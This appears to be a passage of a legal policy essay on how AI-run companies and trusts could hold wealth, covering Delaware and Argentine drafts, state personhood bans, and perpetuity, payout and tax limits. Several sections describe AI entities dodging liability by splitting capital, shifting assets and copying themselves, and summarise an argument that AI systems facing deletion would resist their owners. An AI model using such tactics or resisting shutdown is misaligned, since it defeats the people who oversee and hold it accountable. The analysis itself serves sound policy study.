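The owner of a business that should keep $5 million available to pay claims could split it into 50 companies with $100,000 each, all run by the same AI agent. The total capital would still be $5 million, but a customer who won a $1 million judgment against one company could collect only $100,000. That company would then dissolve, and the agent would move its work to the other 49. The draft's annual tax of $1,000 per artificial intelligence company would total $50,000 for all 50.

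The sandbox makes this difficult because every innovation needs its own application. The company part of the draft does less to prevent it. It requires "sufficient capital" for the company's actual business, so a judge could find $100,000 too little for risky work, and a creditor could pursue the member for more. But Delaware taxes each company separately, so the state would gain revenue from the practice that weakens its capital rule.

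A ceiling on an AIC's assets would be just as easy to avoid. If the limit were $10 million, a founder with $100 million could form ten AICs. A legislator would have to count companies under common control as one, which requires a way to tell when the same AI system or group of systems controls them.

Legal scholars have proposed another company form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to deal with this problem of identity. AI systems would run an A-corp and humans would own it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The A-corp is meant to do two separate things. Through its owners, it connects an AI agent's acts to a human who can answer for them. It is also meant to sort millions of copies and agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can influence the agents directly. Its supporters rely on the agents to organise themselves into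 these units. The agents that control an A-corp could lose its money, so they have a reason to keep out agents that would waste it or expose the company to penalties.

The second idea is attractive but depends on how the agents behave. Agents that cared more about a shared goal than about any one company might sacrifice an A-corp with $100,000 in it, just as the owner in the example sacrifices one company in 50. Requiring human ownership is more dependable. It gives somebody a claim on the profits, which a purpose trust behind an AIC would not. But the requirement would need to apply at every level of ownership, since a rule that accepted any company as the owner would have the same gap as Delaware's draft.

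### Argentina's automated company

Milei announced his plan in the *Financial Times* in early June 2026. He proposed a "non-human corporation" run entirely by AI agents or robots, and committed to leaving AI unregulated (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). Milei said human shareholders "may participate, but are not required" (quoted in Stevens, *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?*, 2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that giving legal personhood to corporations operated by AI could be dangerous, and Milei defended the plan (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026).

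Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the draft companies law that the government prepared in May, is more conventional than the announcement. Its article 14 creates the label "automated company" for a company of any ordinary type that pursues its purpose through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no human workers for its normal operations. The company must declare this in its founding document and put "Automatizada" in its name. The draft has no entity called a non-human corporation.

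An automated company still needs an owner, because under article 1 a company exists when "one or more persons" agree to contribute to a business that will benefit its members. Milei's statement can be correct even so, since the one person can be another company. According to El Cronista, existing Argentine law accepts companies as members but expects humans to represent them. The draft also lets single-member companies own other single-member companies. A foreign entity without owners, such as a Cayman foundation company, could perhaps be the ultimate owner.

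Argentina's draft bans people from posing as owners by lending their names as members, and makes anyone who does so liable without limit for the company's debts. A judge would have to decide whether this covers someone who lends their name to software, since software is not a person who could be the hidden owner. Even so, the threat of unlimited liability might deter more people than Delaware's requirement to name a representative.

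Under Argentina's draft, a private company would need a fixed term, but its founding document could provide for automatic renewal. A company with a 99-year term could continue indefinitely unless somebody stopped the renewal. Only companies that offer shares to the public could have an indefinite term from the start. The draft also allows profits to be assigned in the founding document to any destination, which seems to include reinvestment or an AI system's computing costs.

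| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's automated company |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Exactly one, a human or a Delaware entity | At least one, which can be a company |
| Duration | Perpetual, but up to 24 months for a test in the sandbox | A fixed term that can renew automatically |
| Profits | The company may keep them | The founding document can direct them anywhere |
| Capital rule specific to AI | A minimum with no maximum | None in article 14 |
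| Liability for harm by the AI | The company, and the member in certain cases | The company, and its members if a court disregards the company |

Article 14 makes the automated company liable "with its assets" for harm its AI causes. Members normally risk only what they agreed to contribute. A court can disregard the company and hold its members liable if they use it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victim need not prove an intent to deceive. But under the draft, judges must apply this exception narrowly. A victim of an automated company with few assets could be worse off than a victim of an AIC, because the AIC's member would have a duty to top up its capital.

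A court could dissolve a company whose main and continuing business was criminal, either at a party's request or on its own initiative. Any assets left after its debts were paid would go to the state for public education. A lawful company would not be dissolved under this rule for growing very large.

Argentina's government sent its companies bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill also includes a separate form for DAOs, whose administrators must be human. A competing bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, but puts "human responsibility" in its title and includes rules for identifying a company's real owners. When no human owner exists, such rules commonly identify a senior manager instead. The authorities could then question that manager about an ownerless fund, but the manager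 would have no right to the money and little reason to want it paid out.

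## State laws that deny AI systems personhood and property

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction from Delaware and Argentina and passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho and Utah forbid AI personhood, while Tennessee excludes AI from its legal definition of "person". A bill in Ohio would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

### The laws in force

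Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. It bars the state from granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements", but preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022 (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the law's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

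Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature, local councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Its definition of legal personhood covers the rights and obligations of an individual or any other person, so the ban includes the limited personhood that companies have. The statute's list of eleven excluded things also includes weather and astronomical objects. The statute defines land and bodies of water but not artificial intelligence.

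In April 2026, Tennessee changed the definition of "person" in its state code. The word no longer includes AI, an algorithm, a program, computer hardware or any type of machine, according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, the text as introduced, kept corporations and other companies in the definition. Among other reasons for the bill, the sponsors cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

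North Dakota's 2023 law also appears on some lists of AI personhood bans, including the one in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Liebman's history of the law suggests it doesn't belong there. The original bill would have forbidden personhood for AI and even for corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes.

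No legislature had made software a person before these laws, so they took nothing away from AI systems. They matter mainly because judges might otherwise have extended personhood to an AI system. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts to recognise animals as persons, sued over Utah's law in 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The challenge rests on the separation of powers and was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

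Tony Rost, who wrote that article, objects that none of the laws or bills expires or provides for a scientific review. Rost suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI minds has materially changed. Any later legislature can repeal the laws, so the article overstates their effect when it describes them as closing the question permanently. But a repeal needs a majority that cares enough to act, whereas an expiry date would force a vote.

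More states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law. Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April. The sponsor told HPPR, in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), that he would look for ways to revive some of his ideas on AI. In Washington State, a legislator proposed a bill against legal status for nonhuman entities, using Utah's list. The bill covers AI, but it was mainly a response to voters in the city of Everett giving a river legal rights.

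### Ohio's bill and Kentucky's

Ohio's proposal goes much further than any of the enacted laws. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, no AI system could be a person, marry, own or control property, or bear liability. An AI system also could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company or in any "similar role", and an attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect. Representative Thad Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025, and it was still in committee the following April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. Missouri's *HB 1746*, as summarised by the state's House of Representatives, has nearly the same wording on personhood and marriage.

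Under the most unusual provision of Ohio's bill, all assets that an AI system generates or manages, or that are "otherwise associated" with it, would belong to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation". Truth Terminal's tokens would clearly have belonged to Andy Ayrey under this rule if he had developed, deployed and operated the system himself. But often one company trains a model, a second uses it in a business and a third runs the servers, and the bill does not rank their claims. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, repeats the bill's wording without settling which of them would own the assets.

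In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is a Democrat, while Liebman found that the supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative political and religious outlook, so the idea may be spreading beyond the people who first promoted it.

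The sponsors are concerned with blame rather than wealth. Claggett told News From The States that courts must say clearly that "it is the human who transgressed", not a machine that somebody hid behind. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit that gives a reason to take this concern seriously. The mother of a dead teenager sued the chatbot company Character.AI, which argued that the chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive and that product liability law did not apply. The judge accepted neither argument.

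A legislature can address liability for harm involving AI without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. This rule does not limit what a fund may hold, and the laws that deny AI systems personhood do little more to limit it.

### What the wording would stop

A ban on AI personhood does not affect a company that software controls, because the company is the legal person and owns the assets. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, thinks Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies run by AI. The conflict is more with the ban's purpose than with its wording. The ban has an exception for entities recognised before July 2022, and a court would almost certainly read it as protecting types of entity rather than particular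 ones. A very literal reading would exclude a company formed last year, which would cast doubt on every new company in the state.

Ohio's proposed ban on AI systems owning property has a similar gap. The bill defines the "owner" of an AI system to include any corporation or other recognised entity that controls or operates it. Suppose a zero-member LLC holds $5 million and owns the servers that run its AI system. The LLC operates the system, so it is the person responsible, and the bill would attribute the $5 million to the LLC, which already holds it. The bill would also let victims pursue a parent company or key stakeholder who deliberately left a subsidiary short of capital, but a zero-member LLC has no parent and may have no stakeholders.

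The ban on AI managers could have more effect on Bayern's design. Under that design, the operating agreement commits the company to acting as the software determines but does not appoint the software to any position. A judge could still call that a "similar role" and treat the clause as void. The company would then own its money but might have nobody who could lawfully spend it. A founder could avoid this risk by appointing a human manager who always takes the software's advice, because the bill does not forbid taking advice.

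A trust to keep a model running is safe from the personhood laws because its lawyers already assume that the model cannot be a beneficiary, and so they use a purpose trust. Ohio's rule on assets might apply to it, since a fund for a model's upkeep is plainly "associated" with an AI system. If the trustee counts as the model's operator, the rule changes little. If a judge chose the developer instead of the trustee, the developer could claim a fund that the settlor never meant it to have. The legislature probably did not intend this, but a careful settlor would put the trust in another state.

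Companies from other states keep their status too. An Idaho court would treat a Maryland LLC as a legal person even if software made its decisions. Delaware's proposed AIC is a harder case, because the draft counts the AI agent as a "person" where it refers to the company's manager. Utah bars its courts from recognising legal personhood in AI, so they might accept the company but refuse to treat the agent as its manager. They could still hold the company to contracts that the agent made, as courts do when a business trades through an ordinary program.

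| What a law could forbid | Where | A company that software controls | A trust to keep a model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a legal person | Idaho and Utah | Still allowed | Still allowed |
| AI as an owner | Ohio's bill | Still allowed, because the company owns the assets | Probably still allowed, because the trustee owns them |
| AI as a manager | Ohio's bill | Void if the company appoints the AI system, unclear if it only follows the system's decisions | Still allowed if the trustee makes the decisions |
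| Holding assets for an AI system's benefit | None of these states | Would be illegal if that is the company's purpose | Would be illegal |

Only a ban on benefiting an AI system would apply directly to a trust that pays for the system's upkeep, and such a ban would be hard to draft. A legislature could not simply forbid spending on upkeep, because every business that uses a model pays to keep it running. It would have to restrict the purpose of the spending, for example by making a trust unenforceable if its only purpose is to maintain an AI system. A settlor could respond by adding a second purpose, such as having the model publish a free weather forecast.

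### LoPucki's argument that a ban would fail

LoPucki doubted in 2018 that even a well-written ban would work. He argued that companies and other legal entities with no human controller, which he calls algorithmic entities, are dangerous and that governments are badly placed to stop them.

LoPucki thinks the danger is greatest in crime. Software has no body to imprison and does not fear capture, and it can copy itself and sacrifice a copy without regret. An entity gives the software a legal identity, so people can do business with it without knowing that it is software. He imagines an anonymous LLC that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. The entity would also have a company's rights to privacy, to a lawyer and to spend money on political campaigns. It could create more entities and put other programs in charge of them, and LoPucki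 quotes Bayern's remark that legal personhood is "like fire" because anyone who has it can pass it on.

LoPucki argues that a ban would be nearly unenforceable. Software can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of entity in most countries, so a legislature that closed one form would leave many others open. An entity can also move quickly to another jurisdiction. Governments, especially in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they create, so they could not tell which ones to punish. States that compete for company fees also have a reason to keep asking few questions. LoPucki thinks this competition leads to no meaningful regulation, because companies can choose their regulator and prefer not to be regulated.

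Events since 2018 support him on hidden control, though at first they seemed to contradict him. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the US Treasury which individuals controlled them or owned at least a quarter of them. A company that could name no individual would have stood out. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. It now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in a state.

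Even in full force, the Act would not have identified every ownerless company, because a founder could have paid someone to be named in the report. But deliberately filing a false report was a crime, so a human would have risked prison. Banks still check companies' owners themselves.

The record on charter competition mostly supports him. States competed for perpetual trusts by dropping their time limits, and Delaware's Secretary of State has promoted the AIC partly for its revenue. Idaho and Utah do not rely on company fees as Delaware does and lose no business from their bans, so those bans do not show that states will resist competitive pressure. Wyoming is a better counterexample because it seeks to attract blockchain companies and still requires a human to control every DAO, although the rule does not cover ordinary LLCs.

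LoPucki's claim that regulation is virtually impossible for any government is harder to accept. A national legislature can set rules for every company that operates in the country, wherever it was formed. Congress showed with the Corporate Transparency Act that it could require disclosure from companies in all fifty states at once, though the exemption shows that a later government may lack the political will to do so. Voters can change that more easily than they can change the competition between states.

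### Replies to LoPucki

Some writers see legal identity as a way to control AI agents rather than a way for agents to escape control. Leibo and colleagues propose to "arrest" software like a ship for this purpose. An AI system that never forms a company has no registered agent to receive a lawsuit and no company account for a court to freeze, so on this view LoPucki's killer-broker would be foolish to form an LLC.

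The reply works well for an agent that wants to trade openly and less well for a criminal one, because an anonymous shell company leaves investigators very few leads. But LoPucki acknowledges that human criminals also use anonymous shells. If secrecy is the main problem, a disclosure rule for all companies would address it more directly than a ban on AI control.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that the law could let an AI system with self-awareness and agency serve as a director, partner or manager, just as it gave legal personhood to companies. It considers this desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool. This is a reasonable test for a firm with owners, who lose money if the manager is bad, but it gives little guidance about a company with no owners, because nobody would be measuring the value on their own behalf.

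### "The Rights Monster"

The most recent detailed case against AI-run companies is *The Rights Monster* (2026), by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They reject both routes by which an AI system might become a person: natural personhood, the kind humans have, and juristic personhood, the kind companies have. They think natural personhood requires a lasting conscious self that can suffer or be happy. They consider current systems unlikely to be conscious, and argue that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because so many copies run at once.

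They count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood, a total that seems to include the definitions in Tennessee and North Dakota. Like LoPucki, they think the main way around such laws is through company law. They call a company run entirely by machines a machine corporation, or M-corp. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that an AI system running a company would inherit all the rights that companies have won over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

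The word "inherit" is slightly imprecise, because a human chief executive does not acquire the company's property or its right to speak, and the owners can dismiss one who spends the company's money on a favourite candidate. The warning is much stronger for a company without owners, because nobody could dismiss the software running it.

Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, expects thousands of M-corps to register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursued one, the whole group would file court challenges, move whatever assets it could to sister companies and form new companies to hold them.

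They also argue that fines alone would not deter an M-corp. Suppose a fraud would earn $2 million, with a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a $10 million fine. The fine costs $1 million on average, so a company that cares only about money still expects to gain $1 million. If it keeps only $500,000 within the court's reach, the average cost falls to $50,000. A human manager would also have to weigh a 10 per cent chance of conviction and perhaps prison. Prosecutors would struggle to prove an M-corp's intent, since the evidence could be spread across millions of reasoning logs, possibly in a form people cannot read.

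The deterrence argument holds only if there is no human to charge. A person who sets up an M-corp to commit fraud can still go to prison, as can a human accomplice. The argument applies most clearly to a company whose founder acted honestly and died, and whose software later breaks the law because doing so is profitable.

### Human control and registration

Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy, as Markovic reports it, is to require every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction to name at least one person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. The rule covers companies operating in the jurisdiction because one limited to local companies would not reach those formed in the Marshall Islands. They also propose a national register that gives each AI agent an identifier linking it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and they want international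 anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

The control rule would end Bayern's zero-member company, and it would be much stricter than Delaware's draft, which does not require the human representative to control anything. But it would not prevent an upkeep fund from growing. A human trustee of a Delaware purpose trust can fully control its money and still have a legal duty to spend it only on the model. The rule would let someone stop the software from breaking the law, but it would not entitle anyone to the surplus.

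Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not solved how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. Unlimited liability for people who lend their names, as in Argentina's draft, would partly address the second problem, but it would not deter somebody with no assets.

A register has its own weakness, since an agent can copy itself faster than a supervisor can report the copies. A register would help most if banks and hosting companies refused to serve agents without an identifier, because it would then be hard for an unregistered copy to hold money or rent computers.

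### The case for legal standing

The Future of Life Institute published a declaration that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody should design them to deserve it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes the declaration but takes a different approach, arguing that the ability to act on moral reasons and to form and revise one's own idea of a good life matters about as much to personhood as the ability to feel. It calls on researchers to measure how close AI systems are to having these abilities. Even if a system passed such tests, Utah's judges would still have to deny it legal personhood, as they must for the weather.

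Others defend legal standing on practical grounds. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that basic private law rights are a precondition for regulating advanced AI. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, ask which status would keep the law most coherent over time. They are sceptical of the company model, whose rights a legislature can take away, and consider whether some future systems should have the kind of personhood humans have.

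Hoel's main objection to all such proposals is that rights mean freedom from control. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that the law can already restrict human rights for public safety if it follows a fair procedure. They conclude that American law would allow officials to suspend even an AI system with fundamental rights, if the officials saved its weights and state so that it could resume, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They do not argue for building such systems, and present the off-switch as a fallback in case a ban on developing them fails.

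Switching off an AI system addresses the worry about dangerous behaviour better than the worry about wealth, because the system's investments could keep earning returns. A fund of $1 million that earned 4 per cent a year would grow to about $2.7 million during 25 years of suspension. If the system owned that money in its own name and had a right to resume operating, nobody else would be entitled to spend it in the meantime.

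## Would a perpetuity limit cap what AI systems hold?

Denying AI systems legal personhood does not limit the funds that people can set up for them, so a legislature worried about the size of those funds would have to regulate them directly. Perpetuity limits already do this for some trusts. How well they would work for funds set up for AI systems depends on the legal vehicle used.

| Vehicle | Who must be human? | How long can it last? | May it reinvest all its income? | Who can go to court to stop it? |
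|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable accumulation trust, Pennsylvania | Nobody | For ever | Only for a reasonable period | The charity or the Attorney General |
| Dynasty trust, South Dakota | In practice, the beneficiaries | For ever | Probably | The beneficiaries |
| Purpose trust, uniform code | Nobody | Enforceable for 21 years, unless the state chooses another period | Until a court releases a surplus | The enforcer, or whoever would receive the surplus |
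| Purpose trust, Delaware | Nobody | For ever, except for land held directly | Yes | Possibly the enforcer alone |
| Zero-member LLC | Nobody with control | For ever, if the state allows it at all | Yes | Creditors, the state, and heirs who kept a right to payouts |
| Cayman foundation company | Nobody | For ever | Yes | Creditors, and supervisors unless the constitution prevents it |
| Wyoming DAO | One person in control | Until it loses its members or human control, or does nothing for a year | Yes | Any interested party, on those grounds |
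| Delaware's AIC (draft) | The member's representative and an officer of the registered agent | For ever, but up to 24 months for a sandbox test | Yes | A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General |
| Argentina's automated company (draft) | Whoever represents its owner | A fixed term that can renew automatically | Yes, if its founding document says so | Its owner, or a judge if its main business is criminal |

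Only the dynasty trust and the Wyoming DAO need a human who has a claim on the money or controls it.

### What the existing limits reach

The rule against perpetuities can restrict a dynasty trust in states that still have the rule, such as New York, because the interests of unborn descendants have not yet vested.

In a trust for the upkeep of a model, the only future interest is the right to whatever is left when the trust ends. If the settlor gives that to whichever charity is doing the best work on AI safety in 2200, the common law rule voids the gift but does not end the trust. The leftover money generally goes to the settlor's estate instead.

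Judges developed the duration rule for purpose trusts, so it fits an upkeep fund much better. Crown (2009) explains in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities* that such a trust is void unless it is certain from the outset that human beings will own the property outright by the end of the perpetuity period. Crown adds that the rule applies only if the trustees must preserve the capital and spend only the income, since only then could the trust last for ever. On this view, a settlor could avoid the rule by letting the trustee spend capital on computing, even if the fund was so large that the trustee would never need to.

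An Irish judge, FitzGibbon, was stricter in *Re Fossitt* (1934), discussed in legalguide.ie's *Purpose Trusts*. Homan Fossitt had left a third of his estate, a little over £1,000, for the upkeep of the Orange Hall in Dublin. FitzGibbon accepted that the trustees could spend capital when the income ran short, but he considered the trust void because the money might outlast the perpetuity period. He relied on a Privy Council decision against a Toronto man's trust to maintain his house as he had kept it. Paying to keep a model running is much like paying to maintain a building, so a judge who followed FitzGibbon would strike down a trust for a model's upkeep unless the settlor had set a time limit.

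A settlor can easily set a long perpetuity period. Crown describes a Singapore man who left a building to pay for ceremonies in his memory until 21 years after the last of Queen Victoria's then-living descendants died. The court upheld the trust, and the same clause could keep a trust for an AI system going for about a century, though a settlor in Delaware would not need it.

An accumulation rule would slow a trust's growth the most, but England and Delaware, among others, no longer have one for private trusts. None of the three limits applies to the LLC, the foundation company, the DAO or the two proposed company forms, which own their money outright.

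An AI system that the law recognised as a person would be in the same position as a company. The rule against perpetuities does not limit living owners, and it hardly needed to, because people die and their property passes to heirs, creditors and the tax authority. Alexander and colleagues quote the United Nations' definition of legal identity, under which a person's legal identity begins with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate. An AI system might never die, so its property might never pass to others in this way.

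English law once restricted owners that never died. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities*, a 1974 law review note, explains that the "dead hand" originally meant the recipient's hand, typically that of a religious corporation, and not the dead giver's. When a landholder died, his lord could collect payments from the heir, or take the land if there was no heir. A monastery did not die, so the lord lost this income. From the thirteenth century, England's mortmain statutes prohibited religious corporations from holding land. These statutes are a closer precedent for a limit on AI holdings than the rule against perpetuities, because they restricted what an undying owner could hold and not just how a mortal one could give property away.

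### Whether an AI system could be a life in being

A settlor who wanted a longer perpetuity period might try to name an AI system as one of the lives that measure it. The leading authority against this is *Re Kelly* (1932), an Irish case about a trust for dogs. The judge, Meredith, ruled that "'lives' means lives of human beings, not of animals or trees in California". He pointed out that settlors could otherwise name carp or tortoises, which might live for more than a hundred years.

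Making an AI system a legal person would probably not change the answer. A corporation is a legal person, and the US Supreme Court decided in 1908 that it cannot be a life in being. The 1974 note also cites a nineteenth-century Maryland decision that an enslaved person could be one, although the law treated enslaved people as property. The courts looked at whether the life was human, so a legislature that made an AI system a person would have to change that test separately.

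It would be unwise to use an AI system as a measuring life, because people must be able to establish when a measuring life ends. In 1670 an English judge approved a gift that depended on several people's lives, as long as all of them were alive at the start. He compared the lives to candles that are all alight at once, one of which must be the last to go out. An AI system can run as thousands of copies, and its operator can shut them all down and restore one from a backup years later.

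If the system "dies" when its last running copy stops, a trustee could extend the period indefinitely by keeping one copy running. If it dies only when the last backup is gone, somebody would have to prove that no backup survived. American authorities require that evidence of the deaths not be unreasonably difficult to obtain, and a model that thousands of people have downloaded would fail this test.

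Frozen sperm raised a milder version of the backup problem. In 1962 the law professor Barton Leach worried that a man's sperm could produce children long after his death, so that a gift to "my children" might vest too late. He proposed treating the man as alive for as long as his sperm remained fertile. A similar rule for AI would treat a system as alive for as long as someone could restore it, which might be forever.

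A settlor could argue the opposite, that models are short-lived and so a trust for one needs no stated limit. Developers often retire a model within a few years, and the judge in *Re Haines* upheld a cat trust on similar reasoning. Crown thinks the judge was wrong, and mentions a cat in Texas that lived to 38. A stored model could last much longer.

*Re Kelly* helps those who want to limit AI funds, because the perpetuity period could be endless if AI systems counted as lives in being. But the decision restricts settlors very little as long as they can name royal babies as the lives in being instead.

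### A new time limit, tested with numbers

A legislature could write a new limit that covered companies as well as trusts. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule Against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000) quotes a possible model from Manitoba's law reform commission. Under that model, no trust could last more than 100 years, and whoever was in possession of the property at that point would become its absolute owner. This would end a dynasty trust. An upkeep trust has nobody in possession, so the legislature would also have to say who gets the money.

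Such a limit would restrain a fund more or less depending on how fast the fund grows compared with the economy. Over T years, the fund's share of the economy multiplies by

((1 + r) / (1 + g))^T

Here r is the fund's yearly return after costs, taxes and spending, g is the yearly growth of the economy, and the share is the fund's value divided by the economy's yearly output. If r is 5 per cent and g is 3 per cent, the share rises by about 1.9 per cent in the first year, because 1.05 divided by 1.03 is about 1.019.

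| Time limit | Return 5%, growth 3% | Return 20%, growth 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 1.5 times | 6.2 times |
| 90 years | 5.6 times | About 2,500 times |
| 125 years | 11 times | About 53,000 times |
| 360 years | About 1,000 times | More than any economy could contain |

The faster rates are a scenario, not a forecast. But Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* cites economists' estimates that AI workers could speed up economic progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution, so a limit that works only at today's rates would be risky.

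Suppose a fund starts with $1 billion in an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, a share of 0.001 per cent. After 90 years at the slower rates, its share is below 0.006 per cent, which few people would notice. At the faster rates, its share reaches 2.5 per cent over the same period, and the fund takes about 20 years to make the gain that takes 90 years at the slower rates. To hold the gain to 1.5 times at the faster rates, the legislature would have to shorten the limit from 21 years to less than five.

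A five-year limit would be too short for most of what people want long-lived funds to do. The traditional period suited families because it roughly matched the time children take to grow up. A faster economy would make funds grow faster without shortening that time.

These figures assume that returns stay above economic growth for the whole period. A real fund can fall far short, as Thellusson's did, and returns would probably fall once funds like this owned much of the economy. If returns only match growth, a fund's share of the economy never rises and no time limit is needed. But the table describes a single fund, and a thousand funds that size would hold a thousand times as much.

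Resettlement, or moving the money into a new vehicle, is a more serious weakness. Suppose the law makes every upkeep trust hand over its fund after 21 years. The settlor names a friendly company as the recipient from the start, so the company's interest vests at once. In year 21 the company receives the money and puts it into a new trust for the same system. Five such trusts in a row last 105 years, and the fund's share multiplies by 7.5 at the slower rates and about 9,300 at the faster ones, as it would in a single 105-year trust.

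The legislature could prevent this by requiring the money to go to human beings or the public treasury when the time ran out. It would then have to define which vehicles, including ordinary companies, count as serving an AI system, and founders could still go to a state without the rule.

### Payouts, taxes and caps on size

American law already limits one kind of perpetual fund without giving it an end date. A private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company, must spend about 5 per cent of its investment assets each year on its charitable purposes. If it spends too little, it owes a heavy tax on the shortfall.

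If an AI fund had to pay out 5 per cent of its value at the end of each year, its share of the economy would fall by about half in 21 years at the slower rates. At the faster rates its share would still double in 21 years and grow 25 times in 90, compared with 2,500 times without the payout. The payout that keeps a fund's share constant is

p = 1 − (1 + g) / (1 + r)

This comes to 1.9 per cent a year at the slower rates and 8.3 per cent at the faster ones. A fixed 5 per cent is therefore stricter than necessary in the slower economy and too lenient in the faster one. The legislature could instead recalculate the rate every year from the fund's return and the economy's growth.

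A payout rule would also have to define what counts as a payout. A foundation complies by spending money on its purpose. If an AI fund's purpose is to run and improve the system, it could comply by buying the system more computers, and would end up with more computing power instead of less wealth. To prevent this, the payments would have to go to people or charities with no duty to spend them on the system. Those recipients would have a reason to go to court if the money did not arrive, as the church did over Holdeen's trusts, while a time limit gives nobody that reason until the period ends.

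An income tax adapts better to fast growth because it takes a proportion of whatever the fund earns. A tax of 40 per cent would reduce a 5 per cent return to 3 per cent, so the fund would only keep pace with the slower economy. At the faster rates, the necessary tax rises only to 50 per cent. The tax would have to cover gains on investments the fund had not sold, because otherwise the fund could postpone it for decades by never selling.

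A legislature could also tax AI funds at intervals as if their owner had died. Canada already taxes most family trusts in a similar way, charging tax on their gains every 21 years as if they had sold their assets. In the slower economy, a fund's share would grow 1.5 times in 21 years, and a levy of 40 per cent of the fund's whole value would then reduce that share to 0.9 times its starting level. At the faster rates, the share would still grow 3.7 times between levies. If the levy was also due whenever the money moved to a new vehicle, resettlement would not avoid it.

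Crawford proposes a cap on the size of purpose trusts. If the cap covered later growth as well as the settlor's original gift, a fund capped at $100 million could not exceed that amount, whatever its rate of return. But an economy that grew by 10 per cent a year would be 7.4 times larger after 21 years, so the same cap would allow each fund a much smaller share of it. Tying the cap to national output would prevent that decline. A founder with $1 billion could still create ten funds, so officials would have to add together all the funds that serve the same system.

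The cap should probably not apply to every business that an AI system runs. A large firm with human shareholders already has people who can take out the profits. The case for the cap is strongest when nobody is entitled to the money, as with a Delaware purpose trust or a zero-member LLC.

The Law Reform Commission instead recommended abolishing the rule against perpetuities and letting courts vary trusts whose circumstances had changed in ways the settlor did not foresee. That power would help if a trust was maintaining a model that no longer worked, but it would do little about a fund that was growing as its settlor intended. Someone would also still have to apply to the court.

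### Whether a cap would make AI systems less cooperative

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein worry that AI systems will have too little property rather than too much. They consider future systems that can make long-term plans, have their own goals and belong to companies that can delete them at will. Such a system has good reason to resist its owners, which gives them good reason to shut it down before it can.

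They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with made-up payoffs. If humans and AI systems attack each other, each side gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although both would have preferred peace.

Contract and property rights add a third option, trade. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized. The system needs property rights as well as contract rights, because it has no reason to trade if its owner can confiscate what it earns.

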